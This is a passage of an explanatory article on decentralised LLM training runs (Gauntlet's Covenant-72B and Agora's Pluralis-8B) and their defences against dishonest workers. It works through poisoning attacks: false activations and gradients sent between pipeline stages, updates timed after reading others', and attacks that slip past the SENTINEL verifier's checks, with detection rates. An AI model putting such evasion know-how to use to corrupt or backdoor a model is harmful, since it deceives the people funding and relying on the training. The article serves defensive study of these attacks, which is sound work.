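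An important weakness is that validators don't have time to test every update. In the 2025 run, the workers averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants, but the validators could test only five participants per round. At least ten of the 15 updates therefore went into the model without a loss test that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a worker could earn a good rating and then send one very bad update.

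Scaling limits the damage from that update. Suppose 16 workers send updates of length 1 and a 17th sends one of length 1,000. The median length is 1, so scaling shrinks the last update to length 1, and it can move the average by only 1/17. The attacker can still repeat a small push in the same direction every round, at least until its rating falls.

Open storage also gives attackers information that a dishonest phone owner lacks. A worker that uploads just before the deadline can read many of the other updates first. It could then measure their mean and spread exactly, whereas attackers in *A Little Is Enough* have to estimate them. Scaling would not stop an attack based on these measurements.

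On average, 24.4 workers were active in each round of Covenant-72B's training, and 16.9 had their updates accepted. Lidin and colleagues' count of rejected updates includes those that failed a check, looked copied or were merely poor, so the difference does not show how many workers were cheating.

### Why the validator does not repeat the work

With public data, a validator could also check a worker by recomputing its update, as a data-centre operator can. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* discusses proof of learning, an existing method that repeats only part of the calculation to save time. This method can show whether a worker followed its instructions, but it cannot reward a worker that did something better. Gauntlet lets workers use more data than they were given or choose their own settings, and pays them more if the model improves.

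Recomputing an update also takes more computation than a loss test. To repeat one Covenant-72B update in full, the validator would have to train on 11.8 million tokens, whereas a loss test uses small samples and needs no gradients. The recomputed update would also be hard to compare with the worker's, because healthy GPUs can round differently. If the validator allowed for such differences, a dishonest worker could hide a small change among them.

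Testing the loss shows only whether an update is useful on the tested text, so a backdoored update might still get a high rating. An exact recomputation would expose such an update, because its numbers would be wrong.

### Pluralis-8B: training while workers come and go

Covenant-72B needed powerful workers because each one held the whole model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a system for smaller machines in *Agora*. They used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, in May and June 2026. The system splits the model into seven stages, each a group of consecutive layers, and each worker holds only one. One consumer GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough to take part.

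Several workers hold copies of each stage. Programs called trainers send every training example through one worker per stage, and choose fast workers more often than slow ones. Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, with room for about 60 at a time. Including returns, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

If a worker stops responding, the trainers stop sending it examples. Any worker in a stage can process any example, so losing workers does not exclude anybody's data or bias the model the way losing slow phones can. Training slowed somewhat when a stage lost many workers.

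A new worker goes through a trial period, because the copy of the stage that it downloads is usually out of date. For its first 400 steps, it receives averaged parameters from the other workers, but its own have a weight of zero. For the next 100 steps, it processes real examples, still with a weight of zero, and after that its parameters count. Slow or broken machines often show up during this trial.

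Workers in a stage train separately between averaging rounds, so their copies of the stage's parameters drift apart. Every 20 steps they average a twentieth of the parameters, which covers the whole stage in 400 steps. If a worker misses a round, it keeps its own values and drifts further. The software makes a worker quit if it fails two out of three rounds, or if its gradients contain invalid values.

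Avraham and colleagues tested how many missed exchanges training could withstand, using a model with about one billion parameters and 16 workers per stage. They made workers time out or disconnect during the exchange, at rates ranging from one round in five to every round. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected workers completed the exchange, so with 16 workers, training could tolerate two missing workers but not three. Once the faulty workers had gone, the loss started falling again, from about 3.04 to 2.97 by the end of the test.

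The threshold comes from one experiment with one averaging schedule, so it could differ in another system. In the main run, many contributors left at once around step 40,000. The loss was briefly disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. It stayed slightly above the loss in a comparison run on a dedicated cluster, though the comparison run lasted a little under half as long.

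### Agora's protection against dishonest workers

Agora relies mostly on deciding who may join. A server called the Authorizer checks that a new machine is running an unmodified copy of the software, then gives it a signed credential that other workers can verify. Credentials expire after a short time, and Pluralis can expel a worker by refusing to renew its credential.

The rule that makes a worker quit after producing invalid gradients is a weaker test than checking the worker's results, because it runs on the worker's own computer. It removes broken machines, but not a machine whose owner has disabled the rule. The averaging formula weights each worker by the number of examples it has processed, and the worker reports that number itself. Federated averaging has the same weakness.

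Avraham and colleagues don't describe any limit on the parameter values a contributor may send. A dishonest worker that got past the software check could therefore control the average within its stage, as it could under plain federated averaging. Their experiments covered slow connections, crashes and missed deadlines, but not deliberately false values, so the successful run is good evidence that Agora can cope with unreliable workers but much weaker evidence that it can cope with dishonest ones.

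### How one worker can corrupt another's gradient

Splitting a model by layers also allows an attack that is not possible when every worker holds the whole model. During the forward pass, each stage sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the next stage. During the backward pass, each stage sends gradients to the previous one. If one worker sends a wrong number, honest workers in other stages use it in their own calculations.

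Suppose a model has three stages, each of which multiplies its input by one parameter. The parameters are 1, 2 and 3, the model's input is 1 and the correct answer is 8. The stages produce 1, 2 and 6, so the squared error is (6 − 8)² = 4.

Now suppose the worker in the middle sends −2 instead of 2. The final stage calculates −6, and the error grows from −2 to −14. These are the gradients that the honest workers calculate:

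| Stage | Correct gradient | Gradient after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| First | −24 | −168 |
| Third | −8 | +56 |

The first worker's gradient is seven times too large and the third worker's has the wrong sign, even though both workers followed the procedure. If the server compared updates within each stage, as Krum or the median does, it might flag the honest workers as faulty.

Systems that only handle crashes do not help with this. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) routes training examples around volunteers' machines that have disappeared. If a worker fails to answer in time, the previous one sends its results to another worker. If the failure happens during the backward pass, the system replaces only the missing part of the route instead of starting again. This cut training time by up to 45 per cent in the paper's tests. But a timeout can only detect a missing answer,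 so it would not catch the worker in the example, which sent its wrong answer on time.

### How SENTINEL checks intermediate results

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence in which all activations and gradients pass between stages through trusted machines called verifiers. Each verifier keeps a running average of what the workers in a stage have sent, and measures how far each new message is from that average.

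The verifier uses past messages to estimate how much variation is normal. Suppose the median of recent distances is 10 and half of them lie between 9 and 11. The usual starting rule flags any distance that differs from the median by at least 1.5 times the width of that range, so the verifier would flag distances of 7 or less and 13 or more. It adjusts the multiplier of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare. It also uses four measures of distance, because an attack may show up on only one of them.

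The verifier bans a worker immediately if its message is a hundred times over the limit, or after five smaller violations. It removes one smaller violation from the count after 100 clean steps. When a verifier flags a message, it alerts the verifiers in later stages so that they don't flag honest workers for errors that began earlier.

The main tests used 128 workers and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A quarter of the workers in each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers attacked at the same time. The table shows the final loss and the percentage of attackers that SENTINEL caught. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

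| What attackers send | Loss, no checks | Loss, SENTINEL | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros as activations | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations disguised as normal variation | 7.68 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 10.16 | 3.83 | 100% |
| Gradients disguised as normal variation | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Reversed gradients | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
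| Gradients with 1% of the signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

SENTINEL missed every attacker that reversed its gradients, probably because gradients vary around an average near zero. If the average is 0 and the true value is 0.3, the reversed value of −0.3 is equally far from the average.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and they proved that undetected errors can move the final model only by an amount proportional to the detection limit. The worst undetected attack in the table still raised the loss by 0.17, which makes perplexity about 19 per cent higher. That would not ruin the model, but the people paying for the training would probably notice the difference if they had an unattacked model to compare it with.

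Results on larger models were mixed. On a model with 4 billion parameters, trained by 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69 per cent of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. In one test on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught every attacker that sent old activations, but more than 60 per cent of the workers it flagged were honest. SENTINEL also became less accurate when more than 60 per cent of the attackers acted together.

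The method assumes that the verifiers and the first and last stages are honest, that every worker is honest while the verifiers learn what is normal (1,000 steps in these tests), and that fewer than half the workers in any stage are malicious.

The last assumption can fail by chance. The main tests had exactly two malicious workers in each group of eight. If the same 32 malicious workers had been spread at random over the 16 stages, the chance of at least one stage having four or more would have been about 91 per cent. Larger groups make this less likely.

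SENTINEL does not check the averaging between copies of a stage, so it needs a robust aggregation rule for that step. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and Bulyan and found little loss of performance, but they name backdoors as a remaining threat. SENTINEL and Agora both come from Pluralis Research, but *Agora* does not describe using SENTINEL's checks in the Pluralis-8B run.

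### Which powers come back

When the data is public, the organiser can do much that a federated server cannot. It can inspect the training text, although nobody could read all 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B. It can recompute a suspicious update, though this takes extra computation. It can also give any text to any worker, which keeps honest workers' updates similar.

Replacing a worker is easy if others are waiting. Covenant-72B usually had more active workers than it could use, and Pluralis-8B had so many applicants that successful ones typically waited almost six hours. But neither organiser could take a suspicious machine offline and test it the way ByteDance did with its faulty GPUs. Someone whose worker is replaced may also return under another name.

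### Who runs a "permissionless" run

A "permissionless" system lets people join without individual approval, but it can still have someone in charge. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, several validators could score workers, and each had to deposit money that it could lose for misconduct. But the validator with the largest deposit published the saved copies of the model and the list of workers whose updates counted. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could share out these jobs. All the updates also passed through a commercial storage service, so training depended on its reliability.

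Pluralis had more control over its run. It operated the Authorizer, held the first and last stages and kept the saved copies. Contributors could send parameters to be averaged, but only Pluralis's machines calculated the average, because a contributor that left halfway would have spoiled it for everyone. *Agora* concedes that "this run was not decentralized", though its developers hope to remove the central roles eventually.

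Both designs therefore assume, as research on federated learning usually does, that somebody at the centre is honest. A dishonest validator could select only its friends' updates, and a dishonest verifier could ban honest workers.

### What a private federation cannot copy

A hospital network could copy the simpler precautions. It could give a new member a trial period in which its updates have no weight, reject late or malformed updates, issue credentials that expire, and check that every member has the current model. It could also test updates on a small public dataset, as Bant does.

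A federation of hospitals could not copy Gauntlet's comparison between assigned and other data, because nobody can assign patients' records to a hospital or see which ones it used. A fall in loss on public data is also less reliable evidence of honest work when clients' data differ. In Covenant-72B, an honest worker trains on a sample of the same public text as everyone else, so its update should normally improve the model on the rest of that text. But a hospital with unusual patients may honestly send an update that makes the model worse for other hospitals' patients.

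Scaling updates to a common length has a similar drawback. Lidin and colleagues expected honest updates to have similar lengths because their workers trained on random samples. A hospital with rare cases may need a longer update to teach the model anything about them, and scaling would reduce that update's influence.

SENTINEL would be harder still to adapt. Its verifiers read the activations for every example, which can carry information about the patient. Splitting the model among hospitals would also send these activations to other institutions. Secure aggregation would also rule out Gauntlet's loss test, because the validator has to apply each worker's update separately.
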